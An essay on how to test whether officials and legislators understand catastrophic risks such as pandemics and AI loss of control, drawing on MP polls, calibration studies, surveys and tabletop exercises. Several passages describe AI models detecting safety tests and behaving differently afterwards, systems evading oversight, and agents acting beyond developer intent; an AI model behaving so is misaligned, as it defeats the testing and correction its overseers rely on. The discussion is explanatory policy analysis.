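4. Competition discourages caution and rewards companies that let their systems do more without supervision.
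5. A system that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans could prevent people from correcting it.

The ordinary safeguard for a new product is to test it, release it and fix whatever goes wrong. If the third claim is right, tests may miss the fault, and if the fifth is right, nobody may be able to fix it later. Action would stop being useful some time before that fifth stage, but nobody knows how long before. If AI systems take over AI research, as Kokotajlo told the Senate they might, that point could arrive quickly.

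The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives two requirements for a loss of human control over AI. Some systems must be able to undermine that control, and some must use that ability, either because somebody designed them to or because of a technical fault. An official who asks only how capable a system is overlooks whether it would use its abilities this way.

People could also give control away to AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, covers both AI systems actively resisting control and people passively ceding it. A government might, for example, let AI systems run so much of its administration that it could no longer manage without them. An official who thinks only of hostile AI systems would not recognise this risk.

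Questions about AI can reveal understanding just as those about the epidemic can. An official could be asked why a specialist might still worry about a new model that has passed every safety test. The answer "because it might be misaligned" uses the right word but doesn't explain the worry. A better answer is that a model that can detect a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards, so a good result might mean that the model is safe or only that it detected the test. The official could also be asked what would have to be true for a company to be able to correct a fault after release. Someone would have to notice the fault, the system would have to remain correctable, and the company would have to be willing to switch off something its customers depend on.

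An official can answer both questions well and still think the whole chain improbable, because the questions test only whether the official understands the argument.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known rival account in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They don't claim that AI is unimportant, since electricity was also a normal technology in their sense. Their main claims are these:

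1. AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products advance at different speeds.
2. AI will therefore take decades to transform the economy and society, as earlier technologies did.
3. People and organisations will keep control, and supervising AI will become a growing part of many jobs.
4. Superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is not a coherent idea.

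In slides for a talk on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products. A test of a model does not show whether anyone can do useful work with it. On this account, a startling test result should not alarm a minister much, because hospitals, banks and power companies will still take years to rely on the model. They will want proof that it is reliable in minor tasks before they trust it with important ones, which gives people time to find faults. Competition is also less dangerous if customers and regulators punish companies for unsafe products.

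People can adopt this view without understanding it, just as they can the alarming one. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and the model disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers won over by this disappointment might not have understood the thesis. The thesis is mainly about how slowly AI spreads, so a single model, weak or strong, is little evidence either way. Rapid adoption without supervision would be evidence against it.

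The two accounts reach different conclusions, but both are compatible with the claims that developers train AI behaviour and that companies compete. They conflict most over whether people will still be able to check AI systems as the systems improve, and whether organisations will hand over power slowly enough to notice mistakes. The Hugging Face breach does not settle either question. It is strong evidence that AI agents can act in ways their developers did not intend, but it did not put the agents permanently beyond human control.

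### The missing answer key

Specialists agree on how an epidemic works and argue mainly about the numbers, so an examiner can mark an official's answers about one. Answers about AI are harder to mark because specialists disagree about how the risk works. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 found that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

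If an examiner used the first list of claims as the expert model, Narayanan would get a poor mark, although he obviously understands AI risk. If the examiner used the second list, Geoffrey Hinton would do badly. A test that fails either of them would measure agreement with the examiner, and an official who did poorly on it could reasonably ignore the result.

One solution is to test officials only on claims that both sides accept. Assessors could ask how developers produce an AI system's behaviour, what "loss of control" means, or why an ability to cause harm differs from a tendency to cause it. They can mark these answers right or wrong, and neither side can complain of bias. But an official could get full marks without knowing why anyone is worried, because the shared claims leave out the steps in the argument that matter most to the decision.

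Claims that experts agree on also go out of date. In 2025 *The Singapore Consensus* quoted a "broad consensus" that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for loss of control. An examiner who had put this claim in the answer key would have needed to check it with the experts again after the 2026 break-ins.

A second solution is to ask the official to state each side's position well enough that its supporters would accept the statement as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed such a test in 2011, calling it the "ideological Turing test". Judges from each camp read anonymous statements of their own position and try to pick out the ones that opponents wrote. The test works without agreement about who is right, and it exposes officials who know only a caricature of the view they reject. But it rewards fluency, so a good speechwriter could pass without understanding either causal chain,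 and an official who passed might have no idea how to choose between the two positions. Presenting two sides also leaves out experts who hold neither position, such as those who consider loss of control improbable but worth preparing for.

The third solution is to ask what evidence would decide between the accounts. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. An earlier version of their report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), asked whether sufficiently capable AI agents would be developed in the medium term, and whether safety methods and rules would be ready in time to control them.

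Officials could test these claims with measurements. Testers could hide harmful actions in an AI system's work and count how many of them human reviewers catch. If reviewers caught fewer with each new generation of models, that would support the claim that checking gets harder, while if they kept catching nearly all of them, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in human control. A government could also track how long banks or power companies take to let a new model act without a person's approval.

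An examiner could test an official by saying that a new model finds software flaws better than any human expert, and asking which account this supports. A good answer is that it gives little reason to prefer one account over another. The finding shows that the model has an ability that could help it escape control, but not whether the model would use that ability or how much freedom companies would give it. An official who can explain this will also know what to ask the company next.

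This is the most useful of the three tests for decision-makers, but the hardest to mark. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people can hold contradictory worldviews and each find their own almost true by definition, so the two camps may read the same result differently. An official can reduce that problem by asking experts on each side to write down in advance which results would change their minds. The shared claims are still the best place to start, because an official can't judge what any new result means without knowing how developers train a model and how a test could mislead.

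## Testing officials with questions, explanations and exercises

Politicians rarely take comprehension tests, meaning questions or tasks that an examiner can mark right or wrong. The best-known results come from two polls of British MPs, which tested basic probability rather than understanding of any particular danger.

### Coins and virus tests

In late 2011 the polling company Ipsos MORI asked 97 MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two spins of a coin. The answer is ½ × ½, or 25%. Ipsos' *Use of data and statistics* reports that 40% of the MPs got it right, although 77% of MPs in the survey had said they were confident with numbers. In an online poll a year earlier, 30% of the public got it right.

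Ten years later the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, had another company put the question to 101 MPs, and 52% got it right. The most common mistake was to answer 50%, and the share of MPs who made it fell from 45% to 32%, according to the society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*.

MPs had by then spent nearly two years looking at pandemic figures, so they may have improved, but the rise could also be chance. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary between samples of this size, is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 97 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 101), or about 7 percentage points. The 12-point rise is about 1.7 standard errors. If MPs as a whole had not changed, two such samples would still differ by 12 points or more about 9% of the time. In *Behind the numbers*, a commentary for the society, Masters puts the change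 between a fall of 1 point and a rise of 24, and calls an improvement likely.

That calculation accounts only for chance in which MPs took part. The pollsters also changed the format and the wording, and both changes probably made the question easier. Interviewers met MPs face to face in 2011, while the later poll was online, so an MP could look up the answer or ask an aide. The wording changed from spinning "a coin" to tossing "a fair coin", which is clearer. So many MPs were new in 2024 that neither result is strong evidence about the current House.

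The later poll included a harder question. It described a virus test that wrongly gives a positive result to one in 1,000 people who don't have the virus, and asked how likely you are to have the virus if you test positive. The correct answer was "Not enough information to know", and 16% of MPs chose it. They had six options, including "Don't know", so about the same share would have been right by choosing at random.

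As with the breast cancer test, the answer depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the virus test detects 80% of infections, a person who tests positive has a 44% chance of being infected when one in 1,000 people has the virus, and about a 98% chance when one in 20 has it. A minister who doesn't know this could order people with positive tests to stay at home when most of them are not infected.

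An official can do well on such questions without knowing how a pandemic gets out of control, and an MP who gets the coin question wrong may still follow a good explanation of an epidemic. The polls are better evidence about how advisers should present numbers to MPs than about which risks MPs understand.

### How sure officials are, and how often they are right

Officials who deal with catastrophic risks rarely have certain information, so it matters whether they recognise the limits of their knowledge. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested this with 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries, who took the survey as part of courses at four defence colleges. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defence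 than the rest of the world combined.

The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.280. Answering 50% every time scores 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that.

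The officials had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But they expressed too much certainty, which cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were shown was true. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110%. An official asked only how likely a disaster is may therefore give a higher figure than one who is also asked how likely it is not to happen.

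These were quick answers to survey questions, and officials may take more care over real decisions. In an earlier study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were not confident enough. Friedman's results are therefore a poor guide to written assessments that several analysts have checked, but are more relevant to a minister who has to react during a meeting.

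### What "likely" means to the reader

Other people, like Sherman Kent's colleagues, read very different odds into the same phrase. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely ?* (2022) notes that Kent surveyed only 23 intelligence officers, but larger studies have found similar variation. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects several. In one from 1967, people put "likely" at 72% on average. In another, from 1982, a quarter of the answers were below 55% and a quarter were above 85%.

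The word "possible" is even less precise. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), some readers take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. An expert who says an engineered pandemic is possible could leave two ministers with very different ideas of the danger.

*Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) found that people who regularly estimate probabilities agreed no better than others on what probability phrases meant, so practice doesn't seem to help. Most people's figures for "likely" and "unlikely" did not add up to 100%.

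Some organisations define probability words numerically, but their definitions differ. According to *Words or Numbers?* (2025), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for probabilities of 66% to 100%, while British intelligence analysts use it for 55% to 75%. An official who reads both kinds of report has to remember which scale applies.

A quick way to test an official's comprehension after a briefing is to ask what number they would put on the most important phrase, and compare it with the number the expert had in mind. If the two differ widely, the official has misunderstood the expert, whichever of them is right about the risk.

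### What attitude surveys leave out

Most research on what officials think about AI consists of attitude surveys, which record what people believe, fear or favour. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls US officials, surveyed random samples of elected county, town and city officials, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* that agreement with the statement "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

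Officials answered on scales, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so no answer could be wrong. The results are good evidence that support for regulation grew, but they don't show whether officials had learned how AI could cause harm or had only heard much more about it. An official could strongly agree that AI will spread misinformation, as many did, without being able to say how.

The survey also dealt mainly with effects short of catastrophe. Officials gave their views on 17 possible effects of AI, including jobs, surveillance and mental health, but not on loss of control or engineered pathogens. The closest to a catastrophe was war between great powers. Overall, 56% expected AI to make such a war more likely, and 24% said they didn't know.

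Slightly more than half the officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. This is useful for planning a training course, but it measures confidence rather than understanding. Although most of the MPs polled in 2011 were confident with numbers, most got the coin question wrong.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed a more specialised group between 30 April and 15 July 2026, as reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The institute sent 350 invitations, offered each respondent $150 and received 111 completed surveys, a response rate of 32%. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, and 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way.

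The researchers found these people through professional contacts and asked them to suggest others. They acknowledge that the sample therefore probably includes too many people who already thought AI was important. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Max Tegmark co-founded, supported the work.

In the survey's best-known result, respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. They were deeply divided, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%.

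The institute's staff then misreported this result. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, stated that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. But 33% was the median probability that respondents gave, so half of them put the chance at 33% or lower. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the lead researcher as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, although most of them thought it more likely that it would not.

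Another widely quoted figure is that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 of the 111 people gave a definite answer to both questions behind this figure, so the 61% is about 34 people.

The answers also don't show what respondents thought "outside human control" meant. Half of them put the chance of this happening within ten years at 33% or more, yet only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would kill more than 10 million people by 2050. Both views can be right if most losses of control would do limited damage. Some respondents may also have been thinking of a single runaway program, and others of the permanent loss of human power. A follow-up question asking them to describe what would happen could have settled this.

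The survey did contain one accidental comprehension test. Respondents had to name the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that AI would match human abilities in every field. These years can't get earlier as the probability rises. Someone who sees a 50% chance by 2032 can't also think the chance only reaches 10% in 2035. Two people gave their years in exactly the reverse order, and another 17 gave them in some other impossible order. In total, 19 of 111 people, or about one in six, gave a forecast that contradicted itself. Some of them may just have been in a hurry, but most of them worked on the subject.

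### Asking for an explanation

In an explain-back, an official has to explain in their own words what an expert told them and then apply it to a new case, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires them to recognise the right answer. Doctors use the same technique with patients, though not often, and call it "teach-back". In a 2003 study, Dean Schillinger and colleagues recorded appointments between doctors and patients with diabetes, and found that the doctors checked patients' understanding or recall of only 15 of the 124 new ideas they brought up.

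Asking people whether they understand something is a poor substitute for testing them, because they tend to think they understand more than they do. In a 2002 study at Yale University, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step accounts of how some of these devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because many had discovered gaps while writing. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the "illusion of explanatory depth". It was much weaker for knowledge of capital cities and did not appear for the plots of films. People seem to be fairly good at judging whether they know a fact or a story, but not whether they know how something works.

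Philip Fernbach and colleagues found the same illusion with public policy. In a 2013 study, they asked Americans how well they understood proposals such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain, step by step, how a policy would work, but not after listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it.

To find out whether a minister understands a risk, an interviewer should ask how the harm would happen rather than why the minister holds a particular position. Politicians are practised at giving reasons for their positions, and can do it fluently about subjects they barely know.

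Explanations are harder to mark than multiple-choice answers. An official who speaks well can make a weak explanation sound complete, and a nervous official may leave out things they know. The interviewer can reduce this problem by asking neutral follow-up questions, such as "What happens next?", and by writing the marking scheme before the interview.

### A sample interview

Suppose a company plans to release an AI model next week that anyone can download and run on their own computer. A specialist tells a minister that the model refuses to help with biological weapons, but that users can remove this safeguard. The specialist estimates that without it, the model would raise a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1% to 5%. (These figures are invented for this example.) The next day, an interviewer asks the minister five questions.

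| Question | Answer that earns two marks | Answer that earns none |
|---|---|---|
| How could publishing this model lead to an outbreak? | It could help someone past a step that would have stopped them, though they would still need the intention, the materials and a place to work | "AI is dangerous in the wrong hands" |
| The model refuses dangerous requests. Why might that not be enough? | Users can remove the safeguard, and the company can't see or stop what they do on their own computers | "The safeguards might not be robust" |
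| A month after publication, testers find that the model is more dangerous than they thought. What can you still do? | Nobody can recall the copies, so what remains is to make the virus harder to produce or prepare for an outbreak | "Order the company to withdraw it" |
| If 200 novices tried to make the virus, how many would you expect to succeed without the model, and how many with it? | Two without it and ten with it | "Five per cent more" |
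| Another company keeps its model on its own computers, but thieves copy it. What is the same and what is different? | The company can't recall the copy or enforce its safeguards, but fewer people have the model, at least at first | "That is a matter for the police" |

Each full answer has two parts, and the minister gets one mark for each. Two people should mark each transcript separately, without knowing whose it is, and then compare their marks. If they often disagree, the marking scheme is too vague. They should give no marks for technical terms alone, because a minister can say "robust" without explaining anything. They should also give no marks for the minister's opinion on whether the company should publish the model, because a minister could score ten and still decide that the benefits are worth the risk.

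The marks for each question are more useful than the total. A minister who gets eight marks but loses both on the question about recalling the model may make the serious mistake of waiting to see what happens after publication. With the marks for each question, the specialist can go back over that one point.

The scheme works because specialists agree that nobody can take back a file after thousands of people have downloaded it. They disagree about how much such models help novices, so the minister has to use the specialist's figure but doesn't have to believe it. A similar interview about loss of control would be harder to mark because there are no agreed answers.

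Five questions can't cover everything, and nobody knows whether ministers who do well on them make better decisions. But the interview would take about 15 minutes and show much more about a minister's understanding than asking how worried they are.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials act out their response to an imaginary crisis while organisers give them updates on it. Most officials never come closer to practising for a catastrophe. The British government ran one called Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016, with about 950 people from government departments, the health service and local emergency teams. Ministers took part in mock meetings of COBR, the emergency committee.

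The scenario was an influenza pandemic already in its seventh week. The players had to decide how to run hospitals with too many patients and too few staff, whether they could move some patients into social care, and how to deal with a very large number of deaths. The organisers recorded what went wrong and drew 22 lessons. They concluded that Britain's plans were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

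The 2020 pandemic confirmed some of this, including the warning that social care could not absorb so many patients. But the organisers were examining plans and organisations and did not publish marks for individual players, so nobody can compare a minister's performance in 2016 with the same minister's in 2020. Players also never faced the most important decision of early 2020, whether to impose costly restrictions while there were still few cases, because the virus in the scenario had already spread across the country by week seven.

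Officials can also learn lessons from an exercise and not act on them. According to evidence to the COVID-19 inquiry, the government had dealt with only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, is more like a board game. Teams play governments and AI companies. In each round they choose what research to fund, which policies to announce and what to do in secret, such as stealing a rival's technology. The organisers then decide what happens, partly by rolling dice. In a 2024 review of 43 games, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported that races between the teams made the imagined world less stable, and that teams often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them.

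The review drew on the organisers' experience of running the games and did not score individual players. The organisers had also written the rules, which set how dangerous it is to hurry. If the rules make haste dangerous, players will see races end badly, but that result is weak evidence about real races. The games may still teach players a good deal about why rivals find it hard to slow down.

Some events that sound like exercises are really discussions. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held an AI workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The workshop's summary report contains five scenarios for the years to 2030, the main points of the discussion and some policy recommendations, according to AI Safety Gov Tracker's *AI and National Security*. A summary like this can't show which participants understood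 the scenarios.

To test understanding, observers would need to record what each player asked for, when they acted and what reason they gave before they knew the outcome. In a pandemic exercise, for example, they could note whether a player asked how fast cases were doubling and how long people took to fall seriously ill. The reason matters because a player can make a good decision by luck. Observers should also question players separately, since a minister who makes the right choice may be following an adviser.

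No published study seems to have checked whether officials who do well in such exercises also do well in real crises. Catastrophes are rare, so direct evidence will always be scarce. Organisers could run a simpler check by having epidemiologists and beginners play the same scenario. If the epidemiologists scored no higher, the scores would not be measuring understanding of epidemics.

### Getting officials to take part

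Many officials refuse to take part in surveys. Ipsos approached 325 MPs in 2011 and interviewed 125 of them, or 38%. Those who agree to answer questions about statistics may well be the more confident ones. In most of the groups Friedman studied, more than 90% of officials took part. The colleges had made the survey part of a course, and each official got feedback on their own judgement. Governments could do something similar when they train new ministers and legislators, but they can't force busy ministers to attend.

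Politicians also have good reason to fear embarrassment. The Royal Statistical Society published the MPs' results by party, region and when they entered Parliament, without naming anyone. If an individual minister's marks were published, opponents could use them against the minister. Keeping individual results private would persuade more people to take part, but voters would then learn only how well officials do on average, not whether the minister in charge of AI understands it.

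Promising officials that their test results will stay private only helps if they believe it. The government did not publish its report on Exercise Cygnus, a pandemic planning exercise, but a newspaper obtained the report and published it in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. An official who remembers that may avoid any test that leaves a written record. The person who briefed them could instead ask a few questions at the end of the meeting, without recording the results. This would still reveal misunderstandings in time to correct them, but researchers would have no data to study.

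Nobody can be sure who is answering an online test, because a minister's aide might fill it in or the minister might ask a chatbot. An interview in person solves this. But ministers rely on their staff for much of what they know, so it also makes sense to test the aides separately with the same questions. If the aide understands the risk and the minister doesn't, the office has the knowledge it needs, but the minister may lack it when a decision comes up in a meeting the aide can't attend.

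Officials can also improve their test scores without understanding the subject any better. Friedman had some officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. Caution is worth learning, but an official who knew nothing could have beaten both groups, with a score of 0.25, by answering 50% to every question. Examiners should therefore also check whether officials give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, which caution alone doesn't enable them to do.

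An adviser could likewise spend an afternoon coaching a minister to give the five answers in the sample interview. The interviewer can guard against this by changing the case each time, for example from a published AI model to a published recipe for a virus. If the coaching also helps the minister explain an unfamiliar case, the minister has learned something, and there is no reason to object.

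## Judging understanding from what officials say and do

Few officials will sit through such an interview, so observers usually rely on proxies that anyone can see, such as a speech, a signature or a vote. A proxy is useful only if officials who understand a risk are more likely to produce it than officials who don't, and researchers have rarely checked this.

### What members of Congress say

zroe1 (2026), in *What Washington Says About AGI*, used AI models to survey the public remarks of every member of the US Congress. zroe1, who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. It also scored how much they feared for humanity's survival, and how far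 competition with China drove their views. Repeating the whole exercise would cost about $300.

Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. zroe1 concluded that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously and named 21: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Seven of the 21 worried mainly about losing a race with China, rather than about losing control of AI.

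The scoring instructions covered what members cared about. On the China scale, for example, a member scored 0 for not mentioning China, 50 for citing it as one reason among several, and 100 for treating it as the only reason. None of the three scales measured whether a member could explain how AI would cause harm. A well-informed sceptic such as Arvind Narayanan would probably score low on taking AGI seriously.

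GPT-4o's scores are also hard to interpret. zroe1 averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigned to each. If it assigned equal probability to 90 and 30, the member got 60. A score of 60 could therefore reflect either a moderate view or ambiguous statements.

zroe1 checked every quotation in the post and many others in the data, and found very few errors. Some of the scores also got a spot check, and zroe1 judged them reasonable but noisy. The post doesn't give the number of scores checked or how often zroe1 disagreed with them. People who have already seen a score may also be inclined to accept it.

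Checking quotations can expose invented ones, but it can't reveal statements that Claude failed to find. Some of the 151 may have spoken about AI in a closed briefing or a local radio interview. At the other extreme, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, is on the list of 21 because of what zroe1 called "very limited public statements". The results also date from January 2026, eight months before dozens of members called for urgent action on AI.

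A sounder study would start with a marking scheme for explanations, like the one for the sample interview. At least two people would mark each statement separately, without knowing the member's name, the member's party or the AI model's score. The researchers would also search by hand for statements by some of the 151 members, to estimate how much Claude had missed.

They would then have to measure how well the markers agreed beyond chance. Suppose two markers each decide that 5% of members take AGI seriously, which is close to the share zroe1 found among members with usable quotes. Even if they chose names at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of members, because both would say no to almost everyone. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa counts only the agreement beyond that, with 0 meaning the level expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the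 markers agreed on 95% of members, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, and only half the names on one marker's list would appear on the other's.

### Who wrote the words

Even a speech that earns a perfect score may reflect the understanding of someone other than the official who gave it. In the summer of 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, filed a summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. The summary's first line included a time and the words "Claude responded:". An aide had copied in a chatbot's answer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

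Politicians have always used speechwriters, and a member of Congress may agree with every word an aide or a chatbot drafts. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, found no sign that AI tools had changed members' policy positions. But speeches written with AI were wordier and referred less often to particular bills or other specifics. That makes them worse evidence of understanding, because they give a grader fewer specific claims to judge. If one AI model drafts a speech and another scores it, the score may have nothing to do with the member's understanding.

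Hearings are somewhat better evidence, because members have to speak for themselves. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* credited members at a House hearing in June 2025 with "situational awareness that would have been unthinkable just months ago". In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi quotes an observer who said that Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". Another member, Neal Dunn, asked about an Anthropic research paper.

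The film clip conveys alarm but does not explain how an AI system would escape control. A question about a particular experiment is better evidence of understanding, though an aide may have written it. The best evidence is usually a follow-up question, because nobody could have prepared it without knowing the witness's answer.

### What state committees write

Official reports take longer to write than speeches and usually involve more people. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports by committees that US states had set up to study AI. They found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. They compared the risks in these reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents.

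| Risk | Share of research documents that mention it | Share of state reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

The committees wrote about discrimination nearly as often as researchers did, but none of them mentioned the possibility that an AI system might pursue its own goals. (The text of the study gives 13% for mass harm instead of 16%, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%. Three reports would be 16.7%, which fits the table if the researchers rounded down.)

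This is good evidence of what the committees left out, but they could have had several reasons for doing so. Eleven of the 18 committees had economic growth among their aims, and ten wanted to improve government services. Oklahoma's report, for example, was a strategy for using AI in state agencies. Vermont's dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Committee members could understand loss of control well and still think it was a matter for the federal government.

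The choice of speakers may have mattered too. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside contributors, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Its report might reflect what those contributors talked about more than what the committee's members could have explained.

Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was also uneven. The research documents were in the catalogue because their purpose was to classify AI risks, whereas the committees had other work to do. Even so, about half of the research documents did not mention AI pursuing its own goals, so omitting it does not prove that the committees were unaware of it.

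Mentioning a risk doesn't prove that officials understand it either. The researchers counted every risk a report named, however little detail it gave. A committee that included "weapons" in a list got the same credit as one that explained how AI could help someone build a weapon and why a company might fail to prevent it.

The vagueness of the recommendations is more revealing. Many reports used terms such as "high-risk" and "misuse" without defining them, and some did not define AI itself. One state's recommendation was simply to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". To turn that into law, a legislator would first have to decide who might misuse what, and how. The committee may not have worked this out, or its members may have disagreed and settled for words they could all accept.

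The researchers interviewed no one, so they could not tell which. They acknowledge that the reports are a proxy and that the members' personal views remain unknown. A few interviews about the vaguest recommendations would have helped, because a member who understood the problem could have explained what "misuse" was meant to cover.

### Signatures and votes

The campaign group ControlAI, which had collected signatures from 125 British parliamentarians for a statement on AI risk by May 2026, makes the strongest claim for a proxy measure of understanding. García Martínez, who leads its briefings, calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that parliamentarians understand the issue, care about it and want others to know. A signature does show that they want others to know, and it is some evidence that they care. But the statement's opening sentence only reports what scientists and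 company heads have said, so a person can sign it without being able to explain how AI might cause extinction.

García Martínez's account suggests the reply that signing is risky. Early supporters thought they were taking a bigger risk by speaking out. A politician who risks ridicule probably means what they say. But people also take risks for beliefs they can't explain, so taking the risk is better evidence of sincerity than of understanding.

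Signing also became easier as familiar names joined the list, and García Martínez writes that more and more constituents contacted their MPs using ControlAI's email tool. Someone who signed late, after hearing from voters and a friend, had reasons to sign that the first few supporters lacked.

A made-up example shows how weak a signature might be as evidence of understanding. Suppose 30% of parliamentarians understand the risk after a briefing, and 60% of those who understand it sign, as do 40% of the others. Of every 100 people briefed, 18 would sign with understanding and 28 without it. Only 18 of the 46 signatories, or 39%, would understand the risk, compared with 30% of everyone briefed. If only 5% of those who didn't understand the risk signed, the share would rise to about 84%.

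Nobody knows the real rates, but ControlAI could estimate them. Its staff could ask each parliamentarian two or three questions at the end of a briefing, before asking for a signature, and then compare the answers of those who signed and those who refused. Some of those who refused would probably do well, because a parliamentarian can follow the whole argument and still oppose new regulation or expect superintelligence to be a century away.

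ControlAI's meetings have produced better evidence of understanding than signatures have. García Martínez recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being switched off. Their surprise suggests they understood how this differs from ordinary software. Another parliamentarian interrupted her to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." A signature could not have shown that this person saw the difference between knowing about a danger and knowing what action would help.

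A vote has more consequences than a signature, but it's harder to interpret because a bill contains many provisions. A commenter on zroe1's study who had recently started working in politics warned that members can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Every bill has flaws they can use as an excuse. Members can also support a bill for reasons unrelated to the risk.

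In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Some senators wanted to protect children online, and others wanted to defend their states' powers. Because nearly all of them voted the same way, the vote doesn't show which senators understand AI risk. Rand Paul later blocked the "kill switch" bill on his own, but his objection did not show that he misunderstood the danger.

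### Vallance's notes on Boris Johnson

Advisers see more than the public does, and some record it. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, kept evening notes during the Covid-19 pandemic. Hallett (2025) quotes several of these notes about the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, a report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

On 4 May 2020 Vallance wrote that Johnson was "clearly bamboozled" in a meeting about schools. Ten days later he noted that Johnson was still confused about the types of Covid test and could follow an explanation during a meeting but then forgot it. In June he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". (If a measure cuts a risk from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000, the risk halves in relative terms but falls by only one in 1,000 in absolute terms.) On 22 July he wrote that Johnson "struggled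 with the whole concept of doubling times".

The July note describes the most serious gap in understanding, because an official who doesn't understand doubling can't work out when it will be too late to act. By July, Johnson had been managing an epidemic for months.

Notes like these have advantages over speeches and signatures. Vallance knew the right answers, wrote soon after the meetings and saw Johnson repeatedly. He could therefore notice when Johnson had understood an explanation and later forgotten it, which a test at the end of a briefing would miss. *Boris Johnson ‘bamboozled’ by graphs during Covid pandemic, inquiry hears* (Kirby, Newton and colleagues) reports that in September Vallance recorded Johnson's alarm at figures that advisers had shown him six hours earlier.

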